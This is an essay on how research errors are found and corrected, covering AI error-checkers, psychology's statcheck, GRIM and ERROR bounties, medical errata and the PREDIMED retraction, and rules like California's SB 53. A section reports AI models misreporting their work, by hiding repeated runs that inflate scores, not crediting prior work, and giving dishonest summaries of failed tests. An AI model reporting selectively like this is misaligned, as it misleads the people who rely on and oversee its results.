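Two projects grew out of a mistake in a study of black plastic kitchen utensils. Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) recounts how media outlets warned in late 2024 that the utensils contained worrying levels of flame retardants. The researchers' arithmetic error had made one chemical seem to exceed the safe limit when its level was a tenth of that limit. Other researchers soon showed that a language model could have found the error in seconds.

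Volunteers run the first project, The Black Spatula Project. They test different models and instructions, often on papers already known to contain errors, and record the results in shared spreadsheets. Volunteer experts then check what the models found. The project had analysed around 500 papers by early 2025. According to heise's *No more calculation errors?*, each analysis cost between 15 cents and several dollars.

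The other project, YesNoError, says that its AI agents use OpenAI's o1 model and that it trains them on artificial examples to find particular kinds of error. Neither project appears to have published how many of its finds experts or the papers' authors have confirmed. The Black Spatula Project told Nature that about 10% of its system's claims of error were wrong. Its founder, Steve Newman, said that finding experts to check the claims was the biggest bottleneck.

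### The cost of false alarms

The blogger lennxa argues in *ai checks papers for errors* that a 10% rate of wrong flags is a small problem. If a tool flags 100 papers out of 100,000 and ten of the flags are wrong, experts need to check only 100 papers. This is a fair point, but the share of wrong flags depends on how many of the papers contain errors, so a tool with a 10% rate in one collection can have a far higher rate in another.

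Suppose a tool checks 1,000 papers. It flags 60% of those with a substantive error and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

| | 300 faulty papers | 30 faulty papers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Sound papers flagged | 70 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are right | 72% | 16% |
| Papers to check for each faulty one found | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Faulty papers missed | 120 | 12 |

The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but when faulty papers are rare, experts spend most of their time on sound ones. The share of faulty papers in the first case is close to the 27% of AI papers in which Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake. The second case may be more realistic for someone looking only for errors that overturn a paper's main result.

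Combining several models finds more errors but can also produce more false alarms. If it raised recall to 80% and the false-alarm rate to 20%, the search for 30 faulty papers would find six more of them and wrongly flag another 97 sound ones.

The 10% rate in this example is an assumption. None of the tests with planted errors measured how often a system flags a sound paper, partly because it is hard to establish that a paper has no errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers and found 71 planted errors. Nobody checked the other comments, many of which may have been correct because the original papers had problems of their own.

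False alarms are easier to measure for citations. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well models detect invented citations. In September 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found about 92% of them and did worst on references with slightly altered titles or swapped authors. In an earlier run, in May, either Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 had a false-alarm rate of 7%, and the other had a rate of 13%.

Even if only 7% of real references are falsely flagged, a paper with 39 real references, the average number per paper in Xu and colleagues' study of invalid references, would get nearly three false flags. An audit also found that the benchmark's answer key labelled 27 real papers as invented, and Sonnet 4.6 had flagged 19 of them.

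### Errors that AI-written research adds

Models increasingly do research as well as check it, and their reports can mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI published in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. After adjusting for slower training, Epoch credited Sol with 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

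Both models made their results look better in their reports. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but in its report it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol didn't mention its repeats in its report.

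GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. It didn't credit the earlier work.

Owen and Bye note that the first two reports "weren't directly untrue". The reports misled readers by leaving things out. In Litvak's test, omissions were the only errors that every system missed. A system that reads only the finished report can't count training runs that the report doesn't mention. It would need the experiment's logs, as Epoch's researchers did.

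In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic tested whether models would report flawed results without comment. It gave each model data and existing analysis code, with either a planted flaw in the data or a fault in how the code handled it. Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Claude Opus 4.8 both noticed the problem every time, but Mythos 5 was less likely to call it a mistake.

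In one case, two of 42 people had no recorded age, and the code counted their ages as zero. This lowered the average age from 37.0 to 35.2. Opus 4.8 corrected the average and explained why. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention", although it told the user that they skewed the results and offered to remove them.

In a second test, models summarised coding work that had gone wrong, for example because some software tests had failed. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 gave them much less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8.

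Anthropic describes these as relatively simple "toy" evaluations and warns that they are less predictive of behavior on long tasks, where such failures are most likely. In Epoch's experiment, which was a much longer task, Fable 5 barely disclosed its repeated runs despite recognizing that they would inflate its score.

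## How does psychology find errors?

Psychologists were checking papers automatically years before language models could. Their best-known tools do simple arithmetic on the numbers printed in a paper, so they take little effort to run and anyone can check what they flag with a calculator. A programme in the field also pays people to look for deeper mistakes, and one of its leading journals reruns analyses before publication.

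### Recomputing p-values

Psychologists usually test their hypotheses with p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and researchers normally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below .05. A paper usually prints the p-value beside the test statistic, which measures the size of an effect relative to the noise in the data, and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Those two numbers determine the p-value.

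statcheck, a free program from 2015, recalculates every p-value it can find in a paper. Suppose a paper reports "t(28) = 2.20, p = .01", meaning a test statistic of 2.20 with 28 degrees of freedom. The usual two-sided test gives a p-value of about .036, so statcheck flags the result. It also allows for rounding. A printed 2.20 could stand for anything between 2.195 and 2.205, so either .036 or .037 would be acceptable.

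The result is still significant despite this mistake. If the paper had printed "t(28) = 2.00, p = .04", the correct p-value would be about .055, and the result would have been wrongly presented as significant. The developers call this kind of error a gross inconsistency.

In 2016, Michèle Nuijten and colleagues reported the results of running statcheck on articles published in eight major psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. Statcheck extracted more than 250,000 p-values from a little over half of the articles. Of the articles with extracted p-values, half had at least one that was inconsistent, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. The average rate of these errors had held steady or fallen over time, although earlier research had suggested that it was rising.

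The share of articles with an error is high partly because each article contains many results. If a paper reports 15 tests and each has a 5% chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 54%. The one-in-eight figure better indicates how many conclusions might be affected.

Even a gross inconsistency doesn't show which number is wrong. In August 2016, automated statcheck reports appeared as public comments on tens of thousands of published papers, and some of the researchers replied. In one reply collected by Altmetric, which tracks online discussion of research, the researchers said that their p-values were right but their degrees of freedom were wrong. In another, the researchers said they had misplaced the decimal points in two p-values. Both papers had reporting errors, but the first paper's statistical conclusion stands.

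Some flags are false alarms. Researchers who run three tests may multiply each p-value by three to allow for the extra chances of a fluke. The .036 in the first example would then become .11, which looks like a gross inconsistency beside the original test statistic, although the researchers did nothing wrong. An early version of statcheck also misread some t and F tests as chi-square tests, but removing those cases from the 2016 results lowered the error rates only slightly. False alarms from adjusted p-values are harder to remove because a paper may explain the adjustment several pages away from the result.

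The program is also limited to results in the American Psychological Association's standard format, such as the "t(28) = 2.20" above. It skips results in tables or in slightly different notation. *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature* (Pleunes, 2025) explored whether AI could extract the numbers and leave the arithmetic to the existing tools. This approach is attractive because a person can check the extracted numbers against the page in case the language model misread them.

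*Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* made statcheck part of their peer review. Nuijten and Jelte Wicherts later compared them with two similar journals that had not, and found that inconsistencies fell considerably faster at the journals using the tool. The journals chose to adopt it, so other reforms there could explain some of the difference. But statcheck probably contributed, since it catches misprints before publication.

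### Averages that cannot exist

GRIM, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", needs even less information. It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as answers on a scale from 1 to 7. If 28 people each give one answer, their average must be a whole number divided by 28:

145 ÷ 28 = 5.18

146 ÷ 28 = 5.21

No whole-number total divided by 28 rounds to 5.19, so a paper that reports this average for 28 answers contains an error. The error may be in the sample size rather than the average. If one person skipped the question, the other 27 answers could add up to 140, and 140 ÷ 27 rounds to 5.19.

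GRIM works best on small samples. With 28 answers, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible averages, so GRIM would catch about 72% of random wrong averages. It would catch 10% with 90 answers and none with 100 or more, because every two-decimal value is then possible. Scales with several questions reach that limit with fewer people. When 28 people answer four questions each, the average covers 112 answers, so GRIM can't rule out any two-decimal value.

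Nick Brown and James Heathers introduced the method in *The GRIM Test* (2017) and applied it to 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 reported numbers that the method could check. Of those, 36 had at least one apparently impossible average, including 16 with several.

Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind 21 of the articles and received nine datasets. All nine confirmed at least one reporting error, and three of the articles needed extensive corrections. This is good evidence that the results GRIM flags usually contain real mistakes. The evidence is weaker for the 12 articles whose data they didn't get, since researchers may be less willing to share data when they suspect a serious problem. A later method, GRIMMER, extends the idea to standard deviations, which are also limited to certain values when the answers are whole numbers.

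### Paying reviewers to find mistakes

A paper can pass both tests and still be wrong. If the code accidentally drops half the participants, the averages and p-values will still be consistent with each other. Someone has to examine the data and code to find such a mistake.

Errors in psychology are currently found mostly by chance, according to Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) gives Elson's favourite example, from economics. A 2010 paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff influenced European austerity policies. Three years passed before a doctoral student, trying to reproduce the results for a class assignment, noticed that a key calculation used only 15 of the 20 countries it was meant to include. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound.

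One of Elson's collaborators, Ruben Arslan, had already offered to pay people who found errors in his own work. In *Bug Bounty Program*, Arslan writes that an anonymous submission form had brought in only one report, though it led to an erratum. He then borrowed the idea of bounties from software companies, which pay outsiders to report security flaws.

In February 2024, Elson, Arslan and Ian Hussey started a larger programme called ERROR, which pays reviewers to search influential psychology papers for mistakes. It chooses highly cited papers published since 2015, though it has also reviewed at least one from 2014. A reviewer receives up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs depending on how severe the errors are. The paper's authors get 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors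 or none.

University of Bern's *ERROR* lists a budget of 250,000 francs for the four years to January 2028. The team planned to review 100 papers, or 2,500 francs per paper. The maximum bonus alone would use all of that amount, so the plan depends on most papers having no serious errors.

Getting authors' consent has been a bigger obstacle than money. Only they can provide unpublished data and code, and they have to commit to taking appropriate action if a reviewer recommends it. By August 2024, authors had agreed to reviews of 17 of the 134 selected papers (13%). Most of the others hadn't replied, and some had lost the data or said they couldn't legally share it. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, and many are students or junior researchers who could damage their careers by criticising senior colleagues.

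The first review, published in May 2024, covered a 2018 neuroscience paper by Jan Wessel. Stanford neuroscientist Russ Poldrack found only minor errors, and the journal's editor saw no need for a correction, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported. Wessel then ran a simulation, which estimated a 96% chance that the review had missed at least one error in the dataset.

Two later reviews also found only minor errors. According to *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, the reviewer had to fix the paper's code to make it run, but then reproduced the main results. The remaining issues were mostly rounding differences, problems with some effect sizes, and a typo. The authors agreed to post the cleaned data and working code.

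*Error report for Joel et al. (2017)* reviews a study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction. The study reported 38 predictors instead of 40, and one result as 1.30% instead of 1.34%. The reviewer, Florian Pargent, was more worried that some of the accuracy estimates were too optimistic because of how the researchers had tested their models. But the researchers had also tested the models on a separate group of people, and those results supported the study's conclusions.

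The most serious of these four reviews, *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)*, found a major error that affected a core conclusion of a 2018 paper on racial bias and killings by US police. That paper measured how disproportionate the killings were by subtracting one proportion from another, which didn't properly adjust for the Black share of the population. Suppose Black people's share of those killed is twice their share of the population everywhere. The difference is 5 percentage points where they make up 5% of the population and 30 points where they make up 30%, even though the killings are equally disproportionate in both places.

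In a model that adjusted for this, white residents' scores on a test of implicit racial prejudice were no longer significantly related to the killings, but their scores on a test of implicit associations between Black people and weapons still were. ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction. Part of the disagreement is about method, because researchers can reasonably measure disproportion in more than one way. The paper's claim that the prejudice result held after accounting for demographics is easier to check, and the new analysis didn't support it.

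Four reviews are too few to estimate an error rate, and ERROR may never produce one for psychology as a whole, because authors who kept good records and feel confident in their results are more likely to agree to a review. The team also wants to know whether reviews are worth their cost. In *ERЯOR*, the summary of a 2026 talk, Elson, Hussey and colleagues list, among the costs to consider, the money that funders might spend on follow-up research based on a flawed paper. Preventing one such grant could save enough to pay for many reviews, but nobody knows how often a review would prevent one.

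### Rerunning analyses before publication

Journals can avoid the consent problem by making a check a condition of publication. According to Psychological Science's *Submission Guidelines*, specialist editors check each paper's transparency at a late stage of review. To test whether the results can be reproduced, they reanalyse the original data, normally with the researchers' own code, and compare the output with the numbers in the manuscript. The journal's *Editorial Board* lists two members of the ERROR team, Arslan and Jamie Cummins, among these editors.

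The journal had earlier tried a gentler approach, awarding badges to papers that shared their data. *What's in a Badge?* examined its April 2019 issue, the first in which every research article had one. Twelve researchers tried to reproduce the results, with at least three assigned to each article. All 14 articles provided some data, but only six provided analysis code and only one was exactly reproducible. Another audit of articles with the badge traced most failures to unclear descriptions of the analysis.

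*Psychological Science* doesn't appear to have published figures on how many manuscripts fail the new check or what the editors find. They probably find a lot of small problems, judging by results from an established data repository that reruns code before publication. About four in five of 26 studies there had errors that stopped the code from running or produced inconsistent results. Most of the errors were minor, and the researchers could fix them before anyone relied on the work.

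People have already reproduced the papers that passed the journal's check, so these papers are useful for testing whether AI can do the check. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* (2026) gave two AI agents 16 such papers from 2025. Each agent had to reproduce hundreds of results, first from the manuscript and data, then with the researchers' code as well. A result counted as reproduced only if every number in it matched.

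| Agent | Without the researchers' code | With the researchers' code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39.5% | 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.3% | 69.9% |

The code made much more difference than the choice of agent. Even so, the better agent left more than a quarter of the results unmatched. An editor who treated each mismatch as a possible error would have about a dozen results to recheck in a typical paper, and most of the mismatches would probably be the agent's own failures. The runs were cheap, at about $2 to $3 each for Claude, so the agents could still save time by confirming the other results.

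The comparison between the agents depends on the scoring rule. Under a stricter rule, GPT-5.5's rate with the code falls to 57.4%, while Claude's barely changes. But the stricter rule often required more precision than the paper reported, so it penalised GPT-5.5 for differences that a reader couldn't see.

In a study across the social and behavioural sciences, political science and economics had substantially higher rates of data sharing and reproducibility than other fields, including psychology (University of Stirling, *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility*, 2026). This is probably because more of their journals require data, code and reproducibility checks. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of journals in the study that required data sharing rose from 27% to 52%.

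### Which checks would work on AI evaluations?

GRIM needs almost no change to work on benchmarks. If a model attempts each of 50 tasks once and either passes or fails, its score must be a multiple of 2%, so it can score 72% or 74% but not 73%. The check works on whole percentages when a benchmark has fewer than 100 questions, on percentages with one decimal place when it has fewer than 1,000, and on those with two when it has fewer than 10,000. AI papers often report more decimal places than their results justify, which makes the results easier to check.

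Anthropic's corrected scores for Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark, pass this test. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so only about 13% of two-decimal scores are possible. Anthropic lowered the score for the model working alone from 83.97% to 83.73%, or from 1,063 correct answers to 1,060, which matches the three answers it said it had marked as wrong. The score for the team of agents fell from 86.81% to 86.57%, or from 1,099 correct answers to 1,096. This drop of three also fits Anthropic's account, in which the team got eight of 11 repeated questions right.

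The check can also mislead. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the best published score was 80.9%. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and 80.9% of 500 is 404.5, so no single run could have produced that score. But two runs with 404 and 405 passes would average exactly 80.9%. A score that is impossible for a single run is therefore evidence of an error only if the paper reports how many times the model attempted each task. Partial credit, excluded questions and weighted averages cause the same problem.

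statcheck would have little to read in a paper that compares models' scores without reporting a test statistic. Its principle still applies to confidence intervals, because the score and the number of questions largely determine how wide an interval should be. For a model that gets 70% of 200 independent questions right, the usual formula is:

95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

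A reported margin of two points would need an explanation. This kind of check would have caught METR's interval of [0, 0] for 15 failures out of 15. The Chinchilla paper's intervals were also far too narrow for the number of experiments, though showing that took more than this formula. The calculation is less conclusive when a model answers each question several times or many questions are about the same passage, because the answers are then not independent.

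There is little good data on how many AI evaluation papers report enough for these checks. The nearest figure comes from the 2019 audit of software that predicts bugs, in which Shepperd and colleagues could not check 29% of the results because the papers left out necessary details. The audit covered a narrow area of machine learning, and current safety evaluations may be better or worse. Reporting the number of questions, the number of attempts and the scoring rule beside each score would take one line in a table.

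Arithmetic checks would have missed several of the most important errors in AI safety results. The 5% cheating rate that Anthropic first published for Claude Opus 4 did not look impossible, and the time horizons METR calculated with the unintended penalty could be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Finding such errors requires the original data or code, which ERROR reviews also require.

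By August 2024, ERROR's team had applied for funding to extend the programme to AI research. In *The case for a bug bounty in ML*, amitrege argues for a similar scheme in machine learning but notes that ERROR was designed to suit psychology. ERROR relies on consent, which would be a particular problem for system cards. A few large companies produce most of them, so a single refusal could prevent the review of a whole series of results. A payment of 250 francs is also unlikely to persuade a company worth billions to open its data.

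## How does medicine correct the record?

Medicine has a more formal system than psychology for correcting errors, although psychology has good tools for finding them. Medical journals have shared rules on when to publish an erratum or a retraction, and a public database links these notices to the original papers. But the system is slow and depends on editors who don't always want to use it.

### Erratum, retraction or replacement

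Under the ICMJE's rules, the right response depends mainly on how much the error changes a paper's findings:

| Effect of the error | What the journal should do |
|---|---|
| The direction and implications of the results stay the same, even if many numbers change | Publish an erratum |
| The results or conclusions change in a major way, but the error was honest and the science still looks valid | Consider retracting the paper and publishing a corrected version |
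| The results and conclusions are invalid | Consider retracting the paper |

A replacement paper has to pass review again, and the ICMJE recommends showing readers how much has changed. An editor may reasonably decide not to correct a paper more than about ten years old, because the authors or the data may be hard to find.

When a journal publishes an erratum, it should list the changes in a notice that appears in its table of contents, post a new version of the article with the date of each change, and archive all the old versions. It should also label old online versions prominently to show that a newer one exists.

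Most doctors and researchers find papers through PubMed, an index run by the US National Library of Medicine (NLM). According to NLM's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, a corrected article's entry links to the correction notice under the label "Erratum in", and the notice's entry links back under the label "Erratum for". Retractions have similar pairs of links, as do papers that a journal has retracted and republished. To be linked, a notice must be labelled and citable, so a silent edit doesn't qualify.

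The National Library of Medicine doesn't distinguish retractions for honest error from retractions for misconduct. It also labels both printing errors and scientific mistakes as errata, because editors don't separate them consistently. Counting PubMed's notices therefore doesn't show how many serious honest mistakes medicine has corrected.

### How often journals publish corrections

Medical journals correct errors in published articles by issuing errata. Hauptman, Armbrecht and colleagues examined 18 months of errata from 20 general medicine and cardiology journals in *Errata in Medical Publications* (2014). They found 4.2 errata for every 100 articles, and 24.2% of the corrected articles had at least one error that materially altered the interpretation of the data. So roughly 1% of all the articles had a published correction of a serious error.

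The rate was much higher in a smaller study of influential papers. Farrah and Rabb (2019), in *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial*, looked at 127 articles that a Canadian agency had used to evaluate drugs and found errata for 24 of them (19%). Of the 38 errors in those errata, six (16%) could affect a study's conclusions. One article had reported a significant improvement at a particular dose when the improvement wasn't significant. Twelve others were trivial errors, such as a misspelled name.

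Important drug trials have many readers, which may explain some of the gap. Hauptman and colleagues also found that errata were much more common in journals with a high impact factor, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's articles. This doesn't show that those journals make more mistakes, because neither study looked for uncorrected errors.

Half of the errata in Farrah and Rabb's sample appeared within 123 days of the article. Errata for major errors took a median of 237 days, compared with 120 days for the rest. Only six errata concerned major errors, but other studies have found the same pattern. In an earlier study of cancer journals, the medians were 8.3 months for serious errors and 3.5 months for others. *Improving the peer-review process and editorial quality* found that *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS* took an average of 468 days to correct severe mistakes and 186 days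 to correct mild ones. Serious errors may take longer because researchers have to redo an analysis, or because they have more reason to argue.

*Does haste make waste?* found that errata for studies of COVID-19 treatments came faster, after a median of 76 days. Only one of the errors was serious. An abstract read "There was severe adverse event recorded in the study group", apparently because someone had left out the word "no".

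Retractions are much rarer. *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that journals and conferences across all fields had retracted 0.12% of the papers they published in 2021. The rate had doubled about every 5.6 years since 1992, and the median delay before retraction was about two years in the last decade of the data. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites a rate above 0.2% for 2022 and says mass retractions have been driving up the total.

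Retraction notices fell by 18.5% in 2025, to 6,844, according to RetractBASE's *2025 insights*, an annual report from an open database. Some of the fall may reflect mass retractions in 2024 and notices that hadn't yet reached the databases. The report also describes a fall in retracted articles from 3,715 to 1,473 as "151% fewer", but the correct figure is 60%.

Retraction rates are a poor measure of how common honest errors are. The most common reason in RetractBASE is fake peer review (16.6% of records), followed by manipulated data or images (10.9%) and plagiarism (6.8%). Methodological flaws account for only 1.9%. Venturini and colleagues found that computer science had about 4.5 times the overall retraction rate, but they warn that databases cover its conference papers inconsistently, which may inflate the figure.

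### The Mediterranean diet trial

The best-known case of retraction and republication is PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of 7,447 people at high risk of heart disease. Researchers assigned each participant to a Mediterranean diet with extra olive oil, the same diet with extra nuts instead, or advice to eat less fat. In 2013 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) that the Mediterranean diets had cut heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease by about 30%.

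The trial's credibility depended on randomisation, which is meant to make the groups alike in everything except diet. John Carlisle, a doctor at Torbay Hospital in England, tested whether the groups in 5,087 published trials looked random, and reported the results in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). Most trial reports list each group's average age, weight and so on at the start in a table. If participants were assigned at random, the size of the groups and the spread of the values determine how far those averages are likely to differ.

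Suppose two groups of 2,500 people have ages with a standard deviation of six years. The difference between their average ages should typically be about 0.17 years:

6 × √(1/2,500 + 1/2,500) ≈ 0.17

A difference of a full year would be almost impossible by chance. Groups that match too closely on many measures are also suspicious, since random assignment should leave some differences.

Carlisle's method flagged 98 trials as suspicious, 16 of which journals had already retracted (Retraction Watch, 2017). Eleven of the 98 were among the 934 NEJM trials in the analysis, and the journal contacted each trial's authors. According to KQED's *Science Says*, five were false alarms, five contained terminology errors that the journal later corrected, and the last was PREDIMED. The method's precision at NEJM was therefore 6 out of 11, or 55%, and only one of the six errors was serious. *JAMA*, another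 leading medical journal, had 518 trials in the analysis but did not review them systematically.

NEJM's editor said the journal had settled ten of the cases within a week. PREDIMED took about a year. Its investigators went back through their records and found three problems:

- Some people had joined the trial with a relative and received the same diet without being randomised.
- One of the 11 sites had assigned whole clinics to a diet instead of individual patients.
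- Another site appeared to have used its randomisation tables inconsistently.

These problems affected, or may have affected, 1,588 participants, 21% of the total. They matter because people who share a home or a clinic tend to be alike in other ways. If one clinic's patients were wealthier than another's, for example, wealth rather than olive oil might explain a difference in their health.

On June 13, 2018, NEJM retracted the paper and published a corrected version. The investigators had rerun the analysis twice, once adjusting statistically for families and clinics and once excluding the 1,588 participants. Cardiovascular disease was still about 30% less common in the Mediterranean diet groups, according to The Nutrition Source's *PREDIMED Study Retraction and Republication* (2018).

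In 2013 the investigators wrote that they had "randomly assigned" participants and that the diets reduced cardiovascular events. In the abstract of *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet* (2018), they wrote that they had "assigned" participants, and they concluded that events were less common among those assigned to the diets. This more cautious wording no longer states outright that the diets caused the difference.

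Agarwal and Ioannidis (2019), in *PREDIMED trial of Mediterranean diet*, questioned whether a replacement was enough. They doubted that the three problems fully explained the odd pattern Carlisle had found, and they thought the trial might have other faults. Whether the remaining evidence deserves trust is partly a matter of judgement, but they also found contradictions that anyone can check. The original paper reported 87 deaths from cardiovascular disease. Later papers from the same trial reported 166 from cancer and 117 from other causes:

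87 + 166 + 117 = 370

The original paper had reported only 348 deaths in total, over the same follow-up period.

Agarwal and Ioannidis also made a mistake when they wrote that the republished analysis had excluded the participants who weren't properly randomised. The investigators excluded them only in an additional check.

The correction to the main paper also didn't cover the 267 other publications that PREDIMED had produced before the retraction. By early 2019, the trial's investigators had published at least five letters about problems in eight of them. *Mediterranean-Style Diet for the Primary and Secondary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, a later review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, took the problems into account. It reports moderate-quality evidence from PREDIMED that the diets prevent strokes, but only low-quality evidence that they have little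 or no effect on deaths.

### Letters that journals wouldn't print

NEJM acted on Carlisle's list, but it had been much less receptive to an earlier project called COMPare. Before a trial begins, researchers are supposed to publish the outcomes they plan to measure. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever look best. The trials in COMPare averaged about 14 planned outcomes. If those outcomes were independent, a useless treatment would have about an even chance of a significant result on at least one.

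Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They compared the 67 trials with their original plans, using a reporting guideline called CONSORT, which lets researchers change outcomes if they declare the change. In 58 of the trials (87%), the researchers had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. The team sent the journals a letter about each:

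| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16, after an average of 150 days |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5, online immediately |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2, online immediately |

The *BMJ* also formally corrected one trial. Comparing a paper with its plan had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial, though NEJM's editors argued that any interested reader could do it. NEJM and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but papers in the five journals included an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each.

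Some of this was a disagreement about standards. NEJM said it had never required authors to follow CONSORT, although CONSORT listed it as an endorser. Editors can disagree about whether a missing planned outcome calls for a correction, even when anyone can check that it is missing.

Other replies were wrong. Researchers in a hepatitis C trial had planned to report patients' results four weeks after treatment ended. NEJM's editors insisted that the paper included this outcome, but they pointed to results from the fourth week of treatment. The COMPare team also made mistakes, but it knew of only two among the 756 discrepancies it identified, and it acknowledged both.

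### What happens after a retraction

Researchers keep using retracted trials. The damage is greatest in meta-analyses, which combine the results of several trials into one estimate, because guidelines for doctors often rely on them. A *BMJ* study by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 1,330 retracted trials and 847 systematic reviews that had included at least one of them in a meta-analysis.

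They then repeated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of them, gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%, and changed in size by more than half in 15.7%. Reviews with the most badly affected results had contributed evidence to 157 guideline documents.

One review compared letrozole with clomiphene, two drugs used to stimulate ovulation. Across four trials, women taking letrozole had an average of 0.40 fewer mature follicles (95% confidence interval 1.68 fewer to 0.89 more). Without the one retracted trial, they had 0.20 more (0.17 to 0.23). A 2019 Canadian guideline cited the review when it advised against using letrozole and similar drugs alone for unexplained infertility. Xu and colleagues don't show that corrected results would have changed the advice in this guideline or any of the others.

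They also write that a retracted trial affects about three reviews on average, but that average covers only the 312 trials that appeared in at least one of the reviews. The other three-quarters of the retracted trials affected none.

Most of the reviewers couldn't have known about the problem, because 62% of the reviews came out before any of their trials had been retracted. For the other 38%, a search of PubMed or a retraction database might have revealed it. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* reports that Cochrane has begun to flag retracted studies in its database of trials and has found dozens of its own reviews that need closer scrutiny.

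### How AI safety compares

Medicine's main advantage is an editor who didn't write the paper and can act without its authors. Journals initiated 85% of the retractions that Xu and colleagues studied, and authors only 9%. A critic of a system card can only ask the lab. Editors can ignore critics too, as COMPare's letters show, but NEJM's handling of Carlisle's list shows how much an editor can do by writing to 11 papers' authors.

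Medical notices are also easier to find from the original paper, whereas old copies of Anthropic's system cards lack the kind of warning that the ICMJE recommends. But PubMed's links to these notices are incomplete. Farrah and Rabb found that MEDLINE, its main component, had marked the original article for only 18 of 26 errata.

AI evaluation has no widely used equivalent of medicine's trial registries. If a lab ran 12 tests of deception and reported eight, readers would have no public plan that listed the other four. Medicine's plans are often hard to get too. Only 29 of COMPare's 67 trials (43%) had a public protocol written before the trial began, so the team relied on briefer registry entries for the rest. Those entries were still enough to reveal most of the discrepancies at some journals.

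AI labs can correct errors much faster than medicine does. Most corrections in Anthropic's changelogs came within 16 days, though the available copies may miss slower ones. The median erratum in Farrah and Rabb's study took about four months. The slowest AI cases, Anthropic's reward-hacking rates and METR's unintended penalty, were closer to medicine's pace but still took far less time than the five years needed to correct PREDIMED.

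A lab's changelog also has the advantage of being in the corrected document. Nine of the 24 corrected articles in Farrah and Rabb's study still contained the error online, with only a link to the erratum. A reader who downloaded one of them could easily miss the correction. Farrah and Rabb recommend that every erratum give both the original and the corrected text, not just state that something has changed. Anthropic already does this in most of the changelog entries that correct more than a typo.

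## What rules oblige labs and authors to correct mistakes?

AI safety has no equivalent of medicine's shared rules on errata. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that bans AI developers from making certain false statements about safety, but none explicitly requires a company to correct a mistake in a published safety report. The European Union's code of practice comes closer, although it is voluntary and covers only serious errors. Conferences and preprint servers mostly leave corrections to the authors.

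### California's ban on false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. When a large developer releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one, it must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card that contains this information counts as the report.

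The report is due by the day of release, but the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require the developer to correct it later. If a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer must report a serious incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If it learns more afterwards, it "may file an amended report", but does not have to.

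The law also bans any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so honesty alone isn't a defence. A company that never tested its scoring code might sincerely believe a wrong number, but a court could still decide that publishing the number was unreasonable.

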